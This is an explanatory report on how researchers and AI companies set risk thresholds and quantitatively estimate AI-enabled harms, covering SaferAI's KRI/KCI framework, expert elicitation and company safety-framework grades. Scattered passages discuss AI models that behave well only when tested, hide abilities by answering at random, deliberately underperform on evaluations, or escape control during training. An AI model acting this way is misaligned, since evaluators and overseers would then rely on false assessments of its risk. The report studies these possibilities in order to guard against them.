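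- raises the attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points
- raises the accuracy, completeness or a similar quality of the plans by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale
- on other measures that compare participants with experts, closes half the gap between non-experts and experts, provided that this is a gain of at least ten points.

Raman and colleagues set their limit at 25, the same figure Anthropic used as a warning line for accuracy. Anthropic's more serious red line was a model that brought non-experts up to expert level.

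The result can depend on how testers grade the plans. Suppose non-experts score 20 without the model and 42 with it, and experts score 60. The model stays under the limit if the scores measure accuracy, because the gain is only 22 points, but crosses it if they are some other comparison with experts, because the model has closed more than half the gap between non-experts and experts. A developer that wanted to release the model would have a reason to prefer a test that measures accuracy.

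The limit is also less cautious than it looks. Suppose an attack has four stages and an attacker has a 10% chance of passing each, so the overall chance of success is one in 10,000. A model that raised the chance at every stage to 34% would stay under the limit, because each increase is 24 points. Yet the overall chance would rise to about one in 75, more than 100 times higher. A company that started with a limit on total risk, as GovAI recommends, might well find a much smaller increase unacceptable.

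Raman and colleagues left the number of likely attackers out of the calculation because they considered such estimates unreliable, and hoped a conservative limit would compensate. In GovAI's terms, that limit is a capability threshold, although the paper's title calls it a risk threshold.

The Berkeley researchers are less confident about their numerical test for deception. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested. They therefore suggest treating a model as an intolerable risk if it tells the two apart at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its aims are safe. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They acknowledge that a deceptive model could hide this ability by answering at random. The test also needs many questions, because a model that guessed every answer on a 50-question test would score at least 60% about one time in ten.

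### From a fixed limit to a network of probabilities

By June 2025 the team thought that models were approaching the companies' thresholds and that the companies' frameworks were inadequate. They argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, published in Tech Policy Press, that thresholds were one of the few things that might stop a company from releasing a model.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the thresholds that AI companies had published for cyberattack risk. Most companies that had set thresholds, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, defined them by what a model could do. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud. xAI relied on its model to refuse harmful requests, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold. Jackson and colleagues found that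 many thresholds depended on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and had little evidence behind them. Google DeepMind's threshold referred to "sufficient uplift", which leaves open how much help is sufficient.

Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative. They propose calculating risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, and they use phishing as a case study. They do not propose a number for the thresholds.

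In a simplified, invented example, a criminal writes a convincing email 20% of the time without AI and 60% of the time with it. One in ten people click on a link in a convincing email, and one in 50 do so in a poor one. The network calculates from these figures that AI raises the share of people who click from 3.6% to 6.8%. If AI also lets the criminal send ten times as many emails, the number of victims rises about 19-fold. If a later study finds that only one in 20 people click on a link in a convincing email, analysts can change that figure and recalculate the results.

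This method could have caught the problem with the four-stage attack, because it combines the stages. It also lets others challenge each assumption. But phishing is a favourable case, since criminals send enough emails for researchers to measure how people respond. Nobody has similar data on biological attacks. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how many victims are too many, which even a perfect estimate of their number would not settle.

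### Did NIST use Berkeley's work?

When NIST asked for public comments on its own planned profile for generative AI, UC Berkeley's team submitted a formal comment offering their profile as a resource. NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024. In it, NIST says that public comments informed the text but does not name the commenters, so this does not show that NIST adopted any particular idea from Berkeley.

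Similarities between the two profiles are weak evidence, because both follow NIST's four functions. Under both, developers should also stop if a risk is unacceptable, but NIST had put that in its general framework ten months before Berkeley's profile appeared. An important difference is that NIST's profile covers only risks with existing evidence and sets aside speculative risks from future systems, while Berkeley's includes the loss of human control over AI.

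Berkeley's borrowing from NIST is easier to document than any borrowing in the other direction. Version 1.1 of Berkeley's profile reproduces many of the actions in NIST's generative AI profile, prints them in italics and credits NIST.

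## What does SaferAI's framework require of a developer?

SaferAI's researchers wanted a procedure that starts from a limit on harm and ends with the safeguards a model needs. GovAI and Berkeley had focused on a model's abilities and written less about how well safeguards must work. SaferAI's framework followed a 2023 dispute over whether the first safety frameworks were good risk management.

### The 2023 dispute

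Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in France in 2023. He had worked for a year on a language-model start-up and co-founded EffiSciences, a nonprofit that has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety, according to the Foresight Institute. He recruited partly from outside the field. Manifund, a charitable grants platform, lists Malcolm Murray, who has more than ten years' experience in risk management, as head of research and James Gealy, a former aviation engineer, as head of standards.

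In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, Campos criticised such policies as poor risk management. Several experts had told him that models at Anthropic's level 3 might carry a 1% risk of catastrophe. He argued that if they were right, the word "responsible" would mislead policymakers into thinking that companies had the risk under control, and "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name.

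Campos also objected to how people defended the policies. When a critic called a company's actual policy weak, a defender could point to the stricter ideal behind it or promise that later versions would be more ambitious. He asked for an example of an industry that had tightened its own rules in this way within five years. His own example was aviation, which took decades and many crashes.

The ideal came largely from METR, an evaluation group then part of the Alignment Research Center. METR had already said in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano agreed in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that they could not replace regulation, but thought that even Anthropic's early policy made the company work more urgently on safeguards. He estimated that a very good policy could cut the risk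 perhaps tenfold, a figure one reader called "wild". His reason was that signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe.

Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, made a more political case in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause in AI development must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their policies. In his view, companies would accept limits on future models more readily than limits on models they were already selling. Governments could then impose the same rules on the companies that had held out.

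Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea and is married to Anthropic's president, answered Campos. He expected policies to improve, because one company can revise its own rules much faster than an industry can revise its standards.

Karnofsky was right about the speed, as Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy by July 2026. Not every change made the policy stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, explains that the February 2026 version dropped the company's commitment to pause.

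Karnofsky had by then joined Anthropic and led that revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company had always kept the right to change the policy, but was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. This concedes much of Campos's complaint about presentation. Karnofsky also gave evidence for Christiano's side, as he believes the policy drove Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Campos told Semafor in July 2025 that writing plans down had been "a big step" for many companies, though he still thought many of the plans were inadequate.

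### From a list of risks to a risk model

Campos and five co-authors published their alternative in February 2025. It has four parts: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. In a later study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), SaferAI used the same four parts to grade twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria.

To identify risks, a developer starts with those that researchers have already described. Campos and colleagues let the developer leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and the developer must record its reasons. This rule is demanding because a developer can't drop a risk, such as a model escaping human control, just because experts disagree about it.

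Open-ended red teaming is meant to find risks that are not on the list. The testers need time, expertise and enough access to the model, and the developer must promise not to suppress what outside testers find. If the testers find something serious, the developer studies it in stages, each more thorough than the last.

The developer then builds risk models. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation combine two kinds of diagram to do this. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a pump that stops, and follows what could happen next, depending on whether the backup pump starts. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A risk model for AI might begin with criminals who use an AI system to find a weakness in a hospital's software. They then write a program to exploit it, get the program onto the hospital's network and lock the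 patient records. Experts can estimate a probability for each step, and the developer can see where a safeguard would interrupt the chain.

### How the tolerance determines the safeguard

In the analysis part, the developer first sets its risk tolerance, SaferAI's name for a risk threshold. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. If severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and quantify only its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

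The developer can divide its total risk tolerance among different dangers. A company that wants its model to be very good at programming might allow more of the total to come from cyberattacks, and would then have to allow less from other dangers.

The developer tracks two kinds of measurable indicator, because staff cannot directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster. A key risk indicator (KRI) shows how high a risk is, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) shows how well a safeguard works, such as the share of would-be attackers it stops. The developer sets KRI and KCI thresholds in pairs. If the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the paired KCI threshold. If they can't, the developer must stop development until they can.

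In an example with invented numbers, a developer will accept a 1% chance per year that its model enables criminals to shut down a hospital network. Experts expect 20 groups a year to try, and judge that full help from a model scoring 60% on the hacking tasks would raise each group's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the added risk is about 20 × 0.5%, or 10% per year. That is ten times the tolerance, so the safeguards must stop nine out of ten groups from getting that help. The KCI threshold for a score of 60% is therefore 90%.

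The risk is roughly *N* × *p* × (1 − *s*), where *N* is the number of groups that try, *p* is the chance of success that the model adds for each group it helps, and *s* is the share of groups that the safeguards stop. The tolerance is the upper limit on this risk, the KRI is a proxy for *p*, and the KCI measures *s*. For a given *N*, any two of the tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold determine the third.

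| What the developer fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| A tolerance of 1% and a score of 60%, which adds 0.5 points per group | Safeguards must stop 90% of groups |
| A tolerance of 1% and a score of 80%, which adds 2 points per group | Safeguards must stop 97.5% of groups |
| A tolerance of 1% and safeguards that stop 80% of groups | The model may add at most 0.25 points per group, so it must score below 60% |
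| A score of 60% and safeguards that stop 80% of groups | The developer is accepting a risk of 2% per year |

The last row describes a company that chooses its model and safeguards without stating a risk tolerance. It has accepted a 2% risk, perhaps without anyone having calculated it. Campos and colleagues expect the third row to be the most common case. Few safeguards exist against the most severe risks, so a developer usually has to take their quality as given and limit the model's abilities instead.

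The share of attempts a safeguard blocks is different from the share of groups it stops. If a filter blocks 90% of individual attempts and a group can make 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99%, so the filter would stop almost no such groups. Campos and colleagues suggest KCIs such as a score on a benchmark of "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) or the number of successful jailbreaks per month. Neither measures the share of groups stopped, so a developer would need its risk model to convert either KCI into that share.

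SaferAI's fictional example links a key risk indicator threshold of 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, to "security level 3" on a scale of how hard a model's weights are to steal. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. (The paper describes the damage as "below" $500 million, which must be a slip.) Protecting the weights doesn't stop a criminal from using the model through a paid subscription, so a developer that sold access to it would need a second key control indicator for its filters.

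The framework's containment KCIs cover theft of the model, and its deployment KCIs cover misuse and accidents once people are using it. A third kind, for "assurance processes", applies when a model is so capable that tests of its abilities can no longer show that it is harmless. The developer then needs positive evidence that the model won't do harm, perhaps from understanding enough of its internal workings.

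As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no process that could give strong assurance of this kind for a large language model, so they ask developers for a credible plan to create one. Hubinger, one of the policies' main defenders, had made a similar proposal for the most dangerous models in 2023. He wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for safety tests that nobody yet knew how to build.

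### Keeping the risk within the limit

Risk treatment means putting the safeguards in place and measuring both kinds of indicator repeatedly. Testing has to begin during training, because a model could escape control before training ends. The testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's full capabilities, and independent outsiders should check their methods.

Developers also need to watch external KRIs, such as growing criminal use of language models. If the number of groups in the invented example rose from 20 to 40, the safeguards would have to stop 95% of them instead of 90%, even though the model had not changed.

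The governance part gives each risk an owner, a senior manager who decides what to do about it. The rest largely follows Schuett's three lines of defence. A chief risk officer challenges the owners, and auditors check the process. A board committee oversees the managers, because the board is supposed to look beyond the next release.

A risk register records each risk's owner, its level with and without safeguards, the paired thresholds and a plan of action. If the share of groups stopped in the hospital example falls to 85%, the yearly risk rises to 1.5%, above the tolerance. The owner then has to fix the filter or restrict the model, the chief risk officer can ask why the filter got worse, and an auditor can later check what they did.

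All this depends on bad news reaching the people in charge. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have reasons to pass on only good news, so executives see a small fraction of what matters. They recommend anonymous reporting channels for staff, and they want companies to report incidents to regulators or an industry body.

### Why most of the work comes before training

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and a team that starts early is under less pressure to lower its standards to meet a release date. Staff can write the risk models, set the tolerance and choose the thresholds before the model is finished. The main jobs left between the start of training and release are measuring the KRIs and looking for surprises.

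The developer uses scaling laws, which are observed relationships between a model's performance and its size or the computation used to train it, to predict which safeguards to prepare. This is the least reliable part of the schedule, because a KRI often measures a particular skill, and Amodei had called such skills unpredictable in 2023. If a developer prepares for a score of 50% and the model gets 70%, the developer urgently needs more safeguards just as the release date approaches. Campos and colleagues accept that scaling laws cannot replace testing.

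Early planning also works only if someone can build the safeguard in time. In early 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought its models might well reach the next capability thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause or restrictions that would slow the company almost as much.

### Why regulators should set the tolerance

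Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. This definition gives a company no special authority to set the tolerance, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through a democratically legitimate process. In the meantime, a company that sets its own tolerance should consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. The companies agree with part of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the trade-off between risks and benefits as a matter for "inclusive public discourse", but that does not necessarily mean the companies want a regulator to set the tolerance.

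Another reason is that risks add up across developers. If five developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of the same kind of catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the public faces a nearly 5% chance each year of at least one. Each developer can stay within its own tolerance while the total risk exceeds what society would accept, and only someone with authority over all five can divide an acceptable total among them.

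Competition also makes voluntary limits fragile. Under SaferAI's rule, a developer that cannot meet a KCI threshold must stop. METR's 2023 proposal let a developer continue, as an exception, if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent them. Karnofsky still thinks that responsible companies should not generally slow down alone. A company that agreed with him could not adopt SaferAI's rule as written, however good its risk models were. A limit that also bound its competitors would remove much of that objection.

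### An ability that no indicator measures

Suppose a developer measures hacking ability by giving tasks to one copy of its model. The model scores 45%, safely below the KRI threshold of 60%. Users then discover that 200 copies working together can break into networks that defeat any single copy. Every indicator is still in the safe range, so the paired thresholds do not require any new safeguard. (This case is invented too.)

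The red team might have found the problem before release, if someone had thought of running 200 copies and had the budget to try. The developer would then have to revise its risk model and thresholds late in the process, under the commercial pressure that early planning was meant to avoid. If the red team missed the problem, the developer might notice suspicious activity in its usage logs or a rise in real attacks. By then the harm might have begun, and a developer that had released the model's weights would have no logs of what people did with their own copies.

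In 2023 Hubinger was fairly relaxed about gaps in testing because he expected most dangerous abilities to rise together, so that a test of one would give warning of the others. Readers of his essay replied that testers could overlook a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, as they might once have overlooked asking it to reason step by step. The 200 copies are a similar problem, because people have changed only how they use the model, so its score has not risen.

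A developer could set its thresholds lower, or leave part of its risk budget unspent to cover dangers it has not imagined. Nobody can calculate how large that reserve should be. SaferAI's framework therefore requires a developer to look for unknown abilities and specifies what to do when it finds one, but even if every indicator is reassuring, the reliability of that result depends on how thorough the search was.

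### What the framework still lacked

When SaferAI announced the framework, it acknowledged that the framework was not "fully adequate yet", because the team had kept it readable for people in AI. The paper describes more serious gaps. Researchers did not understand in enough detail how AI could cause real-world harm to set the thresholds correctly. Existing methods also could not rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold would keep the risk within the tolerance, which is the scheme's central calculation.

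Anthropic's experience suggests how hard this gap is to close. In May 2025 the company applied its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. With a KRI, Anthropic would have known whether its model had passed a certain score, but not how much harm that score implied. SaferAI next tried to estimate the links between scores and harm, and Papadatos and his colleagues began with nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

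## Can AI risk be estimated as it is for reactors and aircraft?

SaferAI took its method from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers need to estimate the likelihood of a meltdown before one happens. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which splits a rare accident into smaller events that are common enough to count. They estimate the likelihood of each event separately and then combine the estimates.

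### How engineers estimate an accident that has never happened

In a hypothetical example, a reactor loses outside power once every 20 years. An event tree would start from that failure and trace its possible consequences, while a fault tree would start from a total loss of power and trace its possible causes. The reactor's two backup generators each fail to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor loses all power once in 200,000 years.

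But a flood could disable both generators at once. If a shared cause like this stops both one time in 1,000, the plant loses all power about once in 18,000 years, and an analyst who left it out would understate the risk by a factor of 11.

In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, SaferAI's researchers use the history of this method to argue for it. US regulators once held that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers. Regulators then needed numbers to argue that such an accident was very unlikely.

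The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its first systematic estimates of reactor accident risk in 1975, in the report WASH-1400. One technical adviser had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics attacked the report, and in 1979 the commission partly rejected its findings. But the report had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such events. The commission's benchmark for reactor core damage is now less than one event in 10,000 reactor-years.

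Although reactors were new at the time, they used familiar parts such as pumps and generators, and engineers could find out how often those failed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI has no equivalent. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep retraining their models, and a capable model may reach its goal in ways its designers did not expect. The paper compares the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

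Nuclear analysts have had to rely on judgement too. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts spent years estimating hundreds of quantities for a later study of five American plants. Unlike AI risk analysts, nuclear analysts could combine their judgement with records of how equipment behaved.

### Wide bands instead of exact numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted the method by giving up precision. Their assessors go through a long list of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and whom it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They then trace paths forward, for example from skill at reasoning to a break-in at a power company, and backward, for example from the manipulation of a whole population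 to the knowledge of psychology it would require.

For each path, the assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood. The likelihood levels run from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, and each covers at least a tenfold range. A spreadsheet converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. If assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasons and may revise their estimates, as in a Delphi study. The team then records the highest remaining estimate rather than an average, which could hide a serious risk.

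With these wide bands, assessors don't have to claim that a chance is exactly 3.7%, but the uncertainty remains. If a path has three steps, each with a chance of between 1% and 10%, the chance of the whole path could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. If assessors report only the highest level, ten separate dangers at that level get the same score as one, although together they are about ten times as likely to cause harm. This makes the score hard to compare with a limit on total risk, and SaferAI's framework requires that comparison.

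Wisakanto and colleagues give up some depth for breadth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI instead studied a few dangers in detail.

### From a test score to a probability

SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025), covered one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have tricked their way into a large company try to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%. The pilot collected experts' estimates of how much that chance would rise if the criminals had an AI model.

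The researchers measured the model's ability with the Cybench benchmark, which records how long the fastest human team took to solve each of its 40 hacking puzzles. They chose five puzzles with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed that it was the hardest one the model could reliably solve and that the criminals had full access to the model. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, estimate the criminals' chance of success, discuss their answers and revise them. The researchers averaged the revised estimates and fitted a curve through the averages.

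The experts thought the criminals' chance would rise from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

The second range is wide largely because the researchers had split the experts into two groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to provide much evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. For the second-easiest puzzle, the final estimates ran from 35% to 45% in Group A and were all 27% or 28% in Group B. If SaferAI had recruited only Group B, the experts would have seemed to agree closely.

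The panel was also very small. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, but two of them could not attend and two more left after an hour. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. For the third puzzle, the published table contains only five estimates, three from Group A and two from Group B.

Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not help, because the experts disagreed about what solving a puzzle meant for real attacks. They recommended tests closer to the harm itself, such as uplift studies.

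### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI published a general method and a report that applied it to cyberattacks. The method, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), multiplies four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

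Researchers first estimate what each factor would be without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps, much as in a fault tree. If an attacker has to complete every step, they multiply the probabilities. If either of two routes would work, they calculate the chance that at least one does. An expert then reviews the figures. To test whether such a review would catch errors, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three.

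Experts then estimate how the factors would change with AI at about five levels of ability. For each factor and level, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers by repeatedly picking one expert, drawing a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. This produces a spread of possible totals. Drawing all the values in each run from one expert keeps related opinions together, since someone who expects more attackers may also expect more damage from each attack.

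The cyberattack report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), contains the nine models. The attackers they cover range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy on other governments. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its Delphi study, and nine took part. The experts gave estimates in two rounds, and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) led a discussion between the rounds.

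The nine experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. That model has ten factors and five levels of ability for each, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, to complete it. For the other eight models, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

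In seven of the nine models, AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. AI that could complete every task in the benchmarks raised the expected damage significantly further. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some models, and from a better chance of success or more damage per attack in others. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

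The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. Some experts seem to have struggled with the task. One apparently overlooked a factor's value without AI and estimated that it would be a third as large with AI. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people aware of their disagreement might. Some did, but for at least one expert, distance from the average had almost no relationship to the width of the range.

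The models assume that safeguards do not restrict attackers' access to the AI, so they supply only part of what SaferAI's framework needs. They connect a key risk indicator, such as a benchmark score, to harm, but do not estimate how much a better safeguard would reduce that harm. They also leave out new defences, including those that use AI.

### Can language models replace the experts?

SaferAI also gave the small-company ransomware model to its simulated experts, to compare them with the nine humans. The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human ones by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%.

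Such gaps grow when a model multiplies its factors. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the ransomware model, human experts in some cases estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The other eight models have no human estimates for comparison.

The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because the five were too alike. They sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI, even though they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could.

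Another problem affects the two models in which current AI seemed to reduce the risk, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the reduction arose because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI.

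For quantities, the method calculates an average as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6, where *a* and *b* are the ends of the fitted range and *m* is the best guess. Suppose the best guess without AI is 100 attackers, in a range from 50 to 1,000. The average is about 242. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 110 to account for AI, but narrows the range to between 60 and 160, the average falls to 110. The model then shows AI reducing the number of attackers by more than half, even though the expert expects AI to attract more.

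Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA security research centre in Germany, are more optimistic about simulated panels. They are not fully independent of SaferAI, because Fritz also co-wrote its cyberattack report. They had simulated panels predict how well various AI agents had scored on three cybersecurity benchmarks. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was at least 0.91. It fell sharply when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, and on two benchmarks it became negative. The panels evidently relied on information about particular agents. Such information helps predict test scores, but the result is weak evidence that the panels can predict how much damage criminals will do.

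Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two human studies with simulated panels, which agreed with the humans on most quantities, though this does not show that either group was right. A clearer benefit was that simulated panels are cheap to rerun. In the ransomware study, the researchers traced one systematic gap between humans and language models to an ambiguous question. They reworded it, reran the panel and got consistent answers.

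### Objections to the numbers

SaferAI had no real-world results to test its models against when it published them, so it makes predictions that could turn out wrong. Murray and colleagues say that one model predicts a substantial rise in a common type of ransomware attack once AI masters BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. The rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. SaferAI also wants to record its predictions before others run uplift studies. But criminals' methods and AI's abilities are changing at the same time, so a rise in attacks would not show that AI had caused it. The absence of a rise would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest the model was wrong.

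Very small probabilities are much harder to test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the researchers' announcement. Even if the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 93% chance of five years without such an epidemic, so five years without one would not show whether the experts were right about the fivefold increase.

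SaferAI acknowledges a related weakness in its own method, which relies on experts' estimates of average damage. People find it hard to account for extremely rare and damaging events in such estimates. Murray and colleagues think their totals are probably too low where these events matter, and recommend modelling the events separately.

Attackers also adapt to circumstances, which mechanical parts such as pumps do not. In the comments on SaferAI's essay, a reader named Fabien argued that the number of attacks could soar if one type became very profitable, and that defenders who were losing money would spend more on protection. SaferAI's models miss both effects because they treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as independent. Fabien thought it would be more accurate to describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do each year.

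SaferAI's researchers agreed that this was probably the biggest drawback of their models. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link. They doubted that a direct question would do better, because experts might answer it with very different scenarios in mind. They also cited older research finding that people estimate more accurately when a question is broken into parts, though they conceded that combining the parts might lose the benefit. They hadn't compared the two approaches but said they would like to.

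Numbers can also look more certain than they are. SaferAI publishes ranges for this reason, and says that a precise figure lets critics identify exactly what they dispute. Fabien made the good point that if experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they actually disagree about how the steps fit together, which SaferAI's researchers decide themselves. A range calculated from the experts' answers leaves out the chance that the model has the wrong structure. The pilot gives some support to SaferAI's side, since several of its experts were answering slightly different questions even about a single step.

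### Is AI too different from a reactor?

Some people doubt that the comparison with older industries is sound at all. The UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) held a session on thresholds at the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and participants included people from nuclear power, aviation, Google DeepMind, Meta and SaferAI. The OECD's account, *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Participants said that numerical limits like those for aircraft would be hard to set for AI because the technology is new, keeps changing, has little record of past incidents and serves many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

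That reply deals with novelty but not the other differences. A reactor does one job, and its design changes slowly, so an analyst can list most of the ways it could fail and spend years improving the estimates. A general-purpose model has many uses, and a new model may replace it within months. SaferAI has responded by limiting the risks it covers. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for gradual harms such as job losses. They had hoped it would apply to a loss of human control over AI, but in the later exchange SaferAI's researchers said they were taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

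Another criticism comes from within safety engineering. In *Safety Co-option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of adopting the field's language while weakening its standards. SaferAI shares part of this concern, since it wants regulators, not companies, to set the limits. But its models could add to the problem if a company quoted one of the totals to suggest that it had assessed its AI as rigorously as an operator assesses a reactor. SaferAI says the numbers are not ready for such decisions.

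### What the models are good for

SaferAI's most modest claim is that the models can show which measurements would be most useful, even if the totals are wrong. An analyst can change one factor at a time, see how much the total changes, and collect better data on the factors that change it most.

The four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the nine models, so none of them is a clear priority yet. Experts disagreed most about quantities, so better records of how many criminals attempt each type of attack, and what the damage costs, might help more than another hacking test. The phishing result, the largest increase in the report, also needs checking because neither benchmark measures how well an AI can deceive people. The simulated experts had to infer this from the AI's performance on technical tasks.

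The nine models assume that benchmark scores reflect what an AI can really do. If testers fail to draw out its full abilities, or if the AI deliberately performs badly, every score will be too low and every model will understate the risk, just as one flood can stop both generators. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all the others if the models included it. If so, the most useful next evaluation may be one that measures how much existing evaluations underestimate an AI's abilities.

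## How do the companies' safety frameworks score?

While learning to estimate risk, SaferAI's researchers also graded AI companies on how well their policies manage it. They published grades in October 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. No company reached half of the available marks in any round.

### Three rounds of grades

In the first round, SaferAI gave six companies scores out of 5. Its researchers examined how each company searched its models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risks, as Chow reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024). Anthropic came first with 2.2, and xAI came last with 0 because it had published almost nothing about risk. Campos said the ratings would serve as a substitute for as long as governments did no assessments of their own.

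In July 2025 SaferAI switched to percentage scores and 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) covered the twelve companies that had kept their Seoul summit promise to publish a safety framework. It excluded Mistral, which SaferAI had rated "very weak" in its first round, because Mistral had not published one.

| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 (as revised in 2026) |
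|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 ("moderate") | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
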